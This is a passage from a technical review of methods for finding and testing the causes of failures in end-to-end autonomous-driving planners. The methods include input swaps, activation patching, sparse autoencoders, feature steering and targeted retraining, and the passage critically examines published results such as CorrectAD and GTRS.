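Correct planning is also harder to define than correct perception. An annotator can mark where the cyclist was, but many plans would have been safe. A replacement plan that stops the car would leave more clearance than one that steers around the cyclist, so using it would attribute more of the failure to planning.

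### When a correct input makes the plan worse

The modules of an end-to-end planner are trained together and can compensate for each other's errors. Suppose perception places every parked car 0.5 m too close, and the planning module has learned to pass at an apparent distance of 0.5 m, which leaves a real gap of 1 m. If the engineer supplies the true positions, the car passes at a real distance of 0.5 m. The swap test would then suggest that the planning module is at fault and that perception was helping, although perception was wrong and the planning module had adapted to its error.

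Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that such effects can occur in systems of separately trained models. They call an improvement self-defeating if it makes one model more accurate but makes a later model that uses its output worse, even after the later model is retrained. One possible reason is that the two models' errors had offset each other. They also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians from stereo images. This is only an analogy for jointly trained planners, but a swap test gives the later stage even less chance to adapt, because it isn't retrained. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* mentions a related difficulty in work on the planner DriveAdapter, where training perception and planning separately left the two poorly matched.

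The format of the input causes trouble too. Seyam and colleagues wanted to run the frozen planning stages of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive on true boxes and lanes. They had to train an adapter $A_\theta$, a small network with 0.83 million parameters, to translate the true scene $b$ into the features that the planning stage normally receives. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\lambda_f\lVert A_\theta(b)-c\rVert_2^2+\lambda_t\lVert \hat\pi(b)-\tau\rVert_2^2$$

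where $c$ stands for the features that the planner computed from the camera images, $\tau$ is its plan and $\hat\pi(b)$ is the plan from the translated scene. The loss rewards the adapter for imitating both.

Seyam and colleagues built this to generate difficult training scenes, which required imitation, but imitation is a drawback in a swap test. If the planner's perception regularly misses distant cyclists, $c$ lacks them, and the adapter can learn to omit them too. The "true" input would then contain the fault under investigation.

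To help with both problems, the engineer can make the same swap in control frames, where the original plan was safe. If the corrected input often makes those plans worse, the swap mainly measures how the planner reacts to unfamiliar features.

### Activation patching

Some planners have no separate modules to swap. For example, the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built collects everything it needs in one vector. Activation patching adapts the swap test to such internal features by swapping activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. The engineer copies some activations from one run into another and lets the rest of the network continue from there.

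Suppose a plan covers 24 m in three seconds and hits a pedestrian at night, while the planner brakes for the same pedestrian in a daylight version of the scene and covers only 10 m. The engineer reruns the night scene but copies in the daylight features for the part of the bird's-eye view around the pedestrian. If $d$ is the planned distance, the share of the braking that this restores is

$$R=\frac{d_{\text{night}}-d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{night}}-d_{\text{day}}}$$

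If the patched plan covers 13 m, $R$ is 11/14, or 79%. The later stages can evidently brake when these features are present, so the fault lies earlier, in how the network processes the dark image. If the patch changes nothing, either the later stages do not use these features or the relevant information is elsewhere. The test needs a version of the scene in which the planner reacts to the pedestrian, because patching between two runs with no reaction restores nothing.

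Motzkus and Bernhard use a version that needs no second scene. They replace one internal feature $z_i$ with its average $\bar z_i$ over the dataset and measure how much an output $f_h$ changes on average:

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb E_z\left[\,\left|f_h(z)-f_h\big(z^{(i\leftarrow\bar z_i)}\big)\right|\,\right]$$

This takes a separate run for every feature. To save time, they first estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, a method called attribution patching:

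$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i)$$

Researchers then run the exact test only on the features with the largest estimated effects. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature, so it can miss a strong effect. For example, an output might equal $\max(0,\,1-2z)$, where the feature's value $z$ is 0.9 in the current scene and 0.1 on average. Small changes in $z$ leave the output at 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but replacing $z$ with its average raises the output to 0.8. A feature that behaves like this in most scenes will not reach the exact test.

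### Sparse autoencoders

Patching a single number is only informative if the number has a clear meaning. Motzkus and Bernhard, like Gagvani and colleagues, start from the view that individual neurons usually have no clear meaning, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in several. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

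Gagvani and colleagues apply it to the 384 numbers from which their planner generates its paths. After rescaling this vector to $\tilde x$, they compute

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde x,\,k)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $\tilde x$. The network has 384 features, of which at most 24 can be active at once. Because so few can be active, each tends to represent something that recurs in many scenes.

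Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. They can also group features that tend to be active together. Gagvani and colleagues found four such groups, for driving straight slowly, driving straight fast, turning left and turning right. They could identify the route instruction from these groups in 98.3% of scenes. This confirms that the features are orderly, but the test is easy because the planner receives the instruction as an input to this vector.

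Motzkus and Bernhard trained autoencoders on GTRS, the planner that scores candidate paths. Their chosen version has 256 features, 64 of them active, and reproduces 99.5% of the variance in the original vectors. Inserting it into the planner lowered the NAVSIM score from 0.524 to 0.497, so the missing 0.5% affected which paths GTRS chose. A version with 1,024 features scored 0.552, higher than the unmodified planner, although it reproduced slightly less of the variance. They preferred the smaller version because larger ones spread speed and route command over many features and were more likely to memorise individual scenes.

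An explanation based on these features therefore applies to the planner with the autoencoder inserted. Before relying on it to explain a crash, an engineer should check that this modified planner still produces the same unsafe plan as the original.

### A "car ahead" concept and the traffic-light score

GTRS has a separate output, called a scoring head, for each NAVSIM criterion. Motzkus and Bernhard used the two patching methods above to trace which features influence which head. They kept a connection if its effect exceeded a set fraction of the strongest effect on that head. These connections form a circuit, a small map from concepts to scores.

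A concept's activation does not show how it contributes to a path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active because a left turn was possible, but it contributed negatively to the chosen path because that path went straight.

The team examined a group of features that respond to a car ahead. These features influenced every scoring head. Some of these connections make obvious sense, since a car ahead limits progress, for example. When the team repeated the analysis for paths likely to hit that car, the features influenced the two collision-related scores much more strongly, as they should.

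One of them, number 58, also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction. GTRS may have learned to rely on the queue instead of the light. If so, its traffic-light score would be least reliable when the car is first in line at a red light.

The patching shows that the feature affects the score, but the explanation is still a hypothesis. The team computed the circuit from only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, and many of those may contain traffic lights. Editing the images to remove only the car ahead, and then only the red light, could separate the two causes. The feature's effect on driving also depends on how it changes the score across candidate paths. If it raises the traffic-light score of every path by the same amount, GTRS will generally choose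 the same path as before.

### Steering a feature

Gagvani and colleagues tested features by increasing them and measuring what the planner does. The new value of feature $i$ is

$$z_i'=\max(0,\ z_i+\alpha s_i)$$

where $s_i$ reflects how much the feature normally varies and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 2. They decode the changed features back into a planning vector, generate new paths and measure properties such as braking and sideways movement. They repeated this for each feature in the 64 scenes where it was most active.

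Adjusting some features changed the plan predictably. Increasing feature 137 raised braking in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. Increasing feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways almost as reliably. These two had the strongest effects of the 340 features that were ever active. Only 68 of the 340 passed the higher of the team's two thresholds for controlling any measured property.

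A harder test is whether increasing a feature directly changes braking in the direction that image edits predict. If adding a stop sign to the image activates a feature, increasing that feature should make the car brake more, and increasing a feature that the edit suppresses should make it brake less. Gagvani and colleagues ran this test with red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, using the features that responded most to each edit. The direction matched in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation between the size of a feature's response to the edit and the change in braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

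The paper describes the agreement as positive but moderate. This overstates it, because a feature that responds to a stop sign is not much more likely than chance to make the planner brake. The feature may represent the sign's appearance without affecting the plan, or the planner may brake only when several features change together. Imperfect image edits could also have weakened the measured relationship.

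The behavior that accompanies a feature in ordinary driving is also an unreliable guide to what the feature does. The correlation between this behavior and the effect of steering the feature was 0.686 for sideways movement, 0.434 for braking and −0.289 for path curvature. Features that were active on sharper bends therefore tended, if anything, to straighten the path when increased. An engineer who names a feature "sharp turn" after looking at its top images could be wrong about what it does.

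All of these tests were open-loop. Gagvani and colleagues also only increased features, so the results do not show the effect of switching one off.

### Do neurons mix concepts at all?

Sparse autoencoders are needed only if individual neurons mix concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard, like Gagvani and colleagues, take this premise from earlier research, much of it on language models. Neurons may not mix concepts to the same degree in a driving planner that learns from images and vehicle motion rather than text.

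A team can easily test the assumption on a particular planner by patching and steering both the planner's original neurons and the autoencoder's features in the same scenes, then comparing how often each produces the expected change in the plan. If the neurons do as well, the team can leave out the autoencoder and avoid the changes it makes to the planner's driving.

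## Testing a diagnosis by repairing the planner

An engineer can test a diagnosis by predicting what a repair will change, then making the repair and comparing the result with suitable controls. If a planner runs a red light because it relies on the queue ahead instead of the light, removing that reliance should make the planner stop at this light and at others like it, without changing how it merges onto a motorway.

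Suppose a planner fails in 40 of 1,000 test scenes, none of which the team used to find the cause. In 20 of the failures the car is first in line at a red light, and the other 20 have nothing to do with traffic lights. The team switches off the suspected feature and counts the failures again. It then restores the feature and, as a control, changes an unrelated one enough to move the planner's internal vector by the same distance.

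| Change | Red-light failures left (of 20) | Other failures left (of 20) | New failures (in 960 safe scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected feature | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Unrelated feature | 16 | 17 | 4 |

Switching off the suspected feature fixes 14 red-light failures, but the unrelated control change fixes four, so only about ten of the fixes support the diagnosis. The other failures hardly change, as the diagnosis predicts, and the repair causes no more new failures than the control does.

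Even this result would not prove that the feature was the only place to make the repair, or the best one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the same point about editing components of language models. The team should therefore also try repairs elsewhere in the planner.

### Fewer collisions through needless braking

As with monitors, a repair that just makes the planner brake everywhere can score well if the test counts only collisions. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle, and paired each with a control scene that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian. When they retrained the planner ReCogDrive on both kinds of scene, its collision-free rate was 75.1%. Leaving out the control scenes raised that rate to 94.4%, but lowered the planner's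 progress score in scenes without a pedestrian from 0.67 to 0.22.

A repair can also work for a different reason than the diagnosis suggests. Over five rounds of training with the control scenes, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 39.0% to 76.5%. Most of the gain came from slowing down before the pedestrian was visible. The score for extra braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. If the diagnosis had been that the planner ignores visible pedestrians, the drop in collisions would have seemed to confirm it, even though the repair had left that fault largely uncorrected.

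### Switching off three features in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard repaired GTRS, which scores candidate paths, without retraining it. They inserted a sparse autoencoder and set three of its 256 features (177, 59 and 71) to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71 because they correlated with 177 and also strongly influenced several heads. The table gives the resulting NAVSIM scores (higher is better).

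| Score | Autoencoder only | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Total | 0.496 | 0.593 |

The share of plans leaving the drivable area halved, and the shortfall in the collision score fell by two thirds. But progress fell by 0.10, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new plans as more conservative. Choosing slower paths in every scene might have prevented some of these collisions, so a useful control would slow GTRS down by the same amount without changing these features.

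The experiment also doesn't compare the repair with switching off three randomly chosen features. This matters because other changes to the same layer also raise the score. The larger autoencoder mentioned earlier, which involved no diagnosis and had no features switched off, improved the unmodified planner's score by two fifths as much as the three-feature repair did.

Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three features represent. They chose the features for their effect on the scores, so the repair shows that these features influence driving but does not test an explanation of any particular failure. Their most specific hypothesis, that a "car ahead" feature stands in for the traffic light, remains untested because they left that feature on. The traffic-light score was also already near its maximum, so a test would need scenes in which GTRS runs a red light.

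### Correcting the choice of path

Gagvani and colleagues attribute much of their planner's error to its scoring stage, which often fails to pick the best of the 50 candidate paths. They kept the planner frozen and trained a small adapter network that uses the sparse autoencoder's features to predict the error in each path's score. Adding the predicted error to the score changes which path the planner selects.

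The adapter reduced the average displacement error of 1.40 m by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The selected path's average rank among the 50 candidates improved from 16.7 to 15.6, while random selection would average 25.5. Better scoring alone improved the plans, which fits the diagnosis, but most of the scoring error remains.

Two controls show that little of the gain depends on the sparse features. The same adapter trained on the planner's raw features achieved 80% of the improvement. Another version, which replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised one and trained it for the task, reduced the error by 2.86%. The sparse features therefore account for about 1 cm of the 5 cm gain, which comes mainly from training an extra network to correct the scores. The team concludes that the sparse features make the relevant information easier to use, which is plausible.

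The result also concerns distance from the human path, not danger, and comes from open-loop tests. For a particular crash, an engineer can check the scoring stage more directly by looking at all 50 candidate paths. If one of them stops before the pedestrian, better scoring could have prevented the collision. If none does, the fault is in how the planner generates paths.

### CorrectAD: new training scenes for a named cause

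Retraining changes far more of the planner than an adapter does. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, automated the whole process, from naming a cause to retraining the planner:

1. Find scenes in which the plan collides with another road user or a barrier.
2. Draw the planner's detections, predictions and plan onto the camera images, and ask a vision-language model (GPT-4o) whether foreground, background or weather caused the collision.
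3. If its confidence in a category exceeds 0.8, ask for a specific cause, and turn the answer into a description of the training data needed.
4. Find existing training scenes that match this description, and take their captions and layouts of roads and objects.
5. Generate new six-camera videos from these captions and layouts with a video model called DriveSora.
6. Retrain the planner on the old and new data, then repeat the process.

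The team tested this on nuScenes and on a private dataset with three million training scenes and 600,000 validation scenes. On nuScenes, UniAD's average collision rate fell 39%, from 0.31% to 0.19%. VAD's fell much less, from 0.22% to 0.20%.

*CorrectAD* reports correcting 62.5% of failures on nuScenes and 49.8% on the private dataset. Its detailed nuScenes results do not support the first figure. UniAD's failures fell from 22 to 14 over three rounds, a reduction of 36%. In the last round, four new failures appeared and 10 of the previous 16 remained, so 62.5% is the share that round did not correct. The paper also states that the collision rate on the private dataset fell by 27%, but its table contains only path errors and hit rates. The average path error fell by 27%, from 0.85 m to 0.62 m.

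An ablation on UniAD helps to separate the effect of targeting from that of adding data:

| Added training data | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated scenes, not targeted | 0.31% |
| Targeted data without DriveSora | 0.29% |
| Generated scenes, targeted | 0.19% |

Adding untargeted generated scenes only matched UniAD's original rate, so more data alone does not explain the result. Targeting evidently helped, though the improvement amounts to only a few failures. The named causes could still be wrong, because the search for matching scenes may have found more rain, darkness and dense traffic, which could reduce failures whatever their cause.

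In one example, the model's explanation attributed a collision in rain to poor visibility and a slippery road that reduced the tyres' grip. The experts' reference explanation also mentioned the slippery road. But nuScenes plans are never carried out, so reduced grip cannot have caused a planned path to overlap another vehicle. Poor visibility could have, and the engineer could test that by removing the rain from the images and rerunning the planner.

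A better control would shuffle the diagnosed causes among the failures before generating the new scenes. If the planner improved just as much, the individual diagnoses would have contributed nothing. The same control would work for *RefineDrive* (2026), which describes training a planner on its own failed paths, each paired with a simulator-based diagnosis and a safe path.

### Retraining only the suspected stage

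Seyam and colleagues tested a narrower diagnosis. Since SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in most of their simulated crashes, they froze perception and retrained only the planning stage. For each planner, they searched for manoeuvres by another vehicle that made a copy of the planner's planning stage collide. They then tried to compute an escape path for each scene, discarded the scenes without one, and rendered 50 of the rest as training videos.

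They compared these scenes with equal numbers of scenes from other sources, using the same training procedure. The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP, which uses a different rendering method from the training videos.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangerous encounters | 17.9% | 34.3% |
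| Near misses, not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison before and after retraining. The benefit depended on which planner the scenes targeted, especially for DiffusionDrive. Neither planner's collision rate rose on ordinary nuScenes recordings, but their average path errors increased by up to 6 cm.

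The experiment lacks a comparison in which only perception is retrained on the same 50 scenes. If that reduced collisions just as much, the case for blaming the planning stage would be weaker. A retrained planning stage can also learn to compensate for a fault in perception, for example by leaving more room around vehicles that perception places farther away than they are.

The choice of test scenes can also exaggerate the benefit of a repair. If a team tests only on scenes where the old planner failed, some will be borderline cases that any slight change would fix. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that retraining on generated scenes lowered a planner's failure rate from 36.8% to 34.0%. In every test scene, the original planner, or a version retrained only on old data, had failed or come within 4.6 m of the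 attacking vehicle. The paper acknowledges that this selection is biased against the version retrained only on old data.

A repair that works in simulation may also fail on the road. Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original planner passed safely in one of five runs, and the version retrained in open loop on the reconstructed scenes passed in four. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in five. A version with further closed-loop training passed in only two runs, although its safe-passage rate in simulation was twice that of the open-loop version (85.9% compared with 42.9%).

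### Sorting failures from logs

All these repairs start with a guess about where to look. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make this guess from the logs of simulated drives. Its planner chooses between three ways of computing a path and can hand a task, such as passing an obstacle, to a separate program called a skill.

After a failed drive, GPT-6 reviews the car's path, the traffic violations, the controls and the planner's choices. It classifies the failure by whether it arose in generating the path, choosing how to compute it, deciding on a skill or carrying out the skill. It separately records events that the scenario caused. If a skill failed, a coding agent changes the program, and the researchers review the change before running new drives.

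Huang and colleagues give no figure for how often this sorting is correct. The full system completed 85.5% of Bench2Drive routes without a violation, but this does not validate the sorting, because the system also has better routing, new skills and further training.

Rerunning a drive with a different choice is a better check of a diagnosis. On 61 of 139 training routes, at least one of the three ways of computing a path failed, and on 32 of those routes all three failed at least once, so switching between them is unlikely to be a reliable repair there. A more specific repair let the planner request a rear camera view to identify approaching emergency vehicles. On five routes that required the car to give way to such a vehicle, the average driving score rose from 70 to 100. This supports the idea that the planner had lacked the right information, but only on those five routes.

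### What a car must record

After a real crash, engineers can repeat these tests only if the car has recorded enough to reproduce the plan. Judging by the logs that *AgentMoT* uses and the tests described so far, the recording should include, with a common clock:

- the camera images as the network received them, including the earlier frames it used, along with the ego state and navigation command
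- the exact software and network version, and any random numbers used to generate the plan
- the detected agents, their predicted paths, all candidate plans with their scores, and the final plan
- the monitor's scores, thresholds and alarms, and which system was in control
- the steering and braking commands, and how the car actually moved

An engineer can recompute the planner's internal features from the exact inputs and network, so the car does not have to store them all. VAD's bird's-eye-view grid alone contains about 10 million numbers per plan, or nearly 3 GB for 30 seconds of driving at two bytes per number. Heavily compressed images may not be enough, because compression can change the features. The engineer should first check that rerunning the network on the saved inputs produces the recorded plan.

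A simulator also records every road user's position, but a car cannot record the position of a pedestrian it never detected. Investigators of a real crash would need to reconstruct any missing positions from the images, other sensors or witnesses. They also have to find the relevant crashes, which gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made difficult for NHTSA.

A single crash gives the team only one failure on which to test a repair. To get similar failures, the team would have to rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary the pedestrian's timing, the lighting and the car's speed. The team should set some of these versions aside before looking for the cause, and add matching scenes in which the car has no reason to brake.
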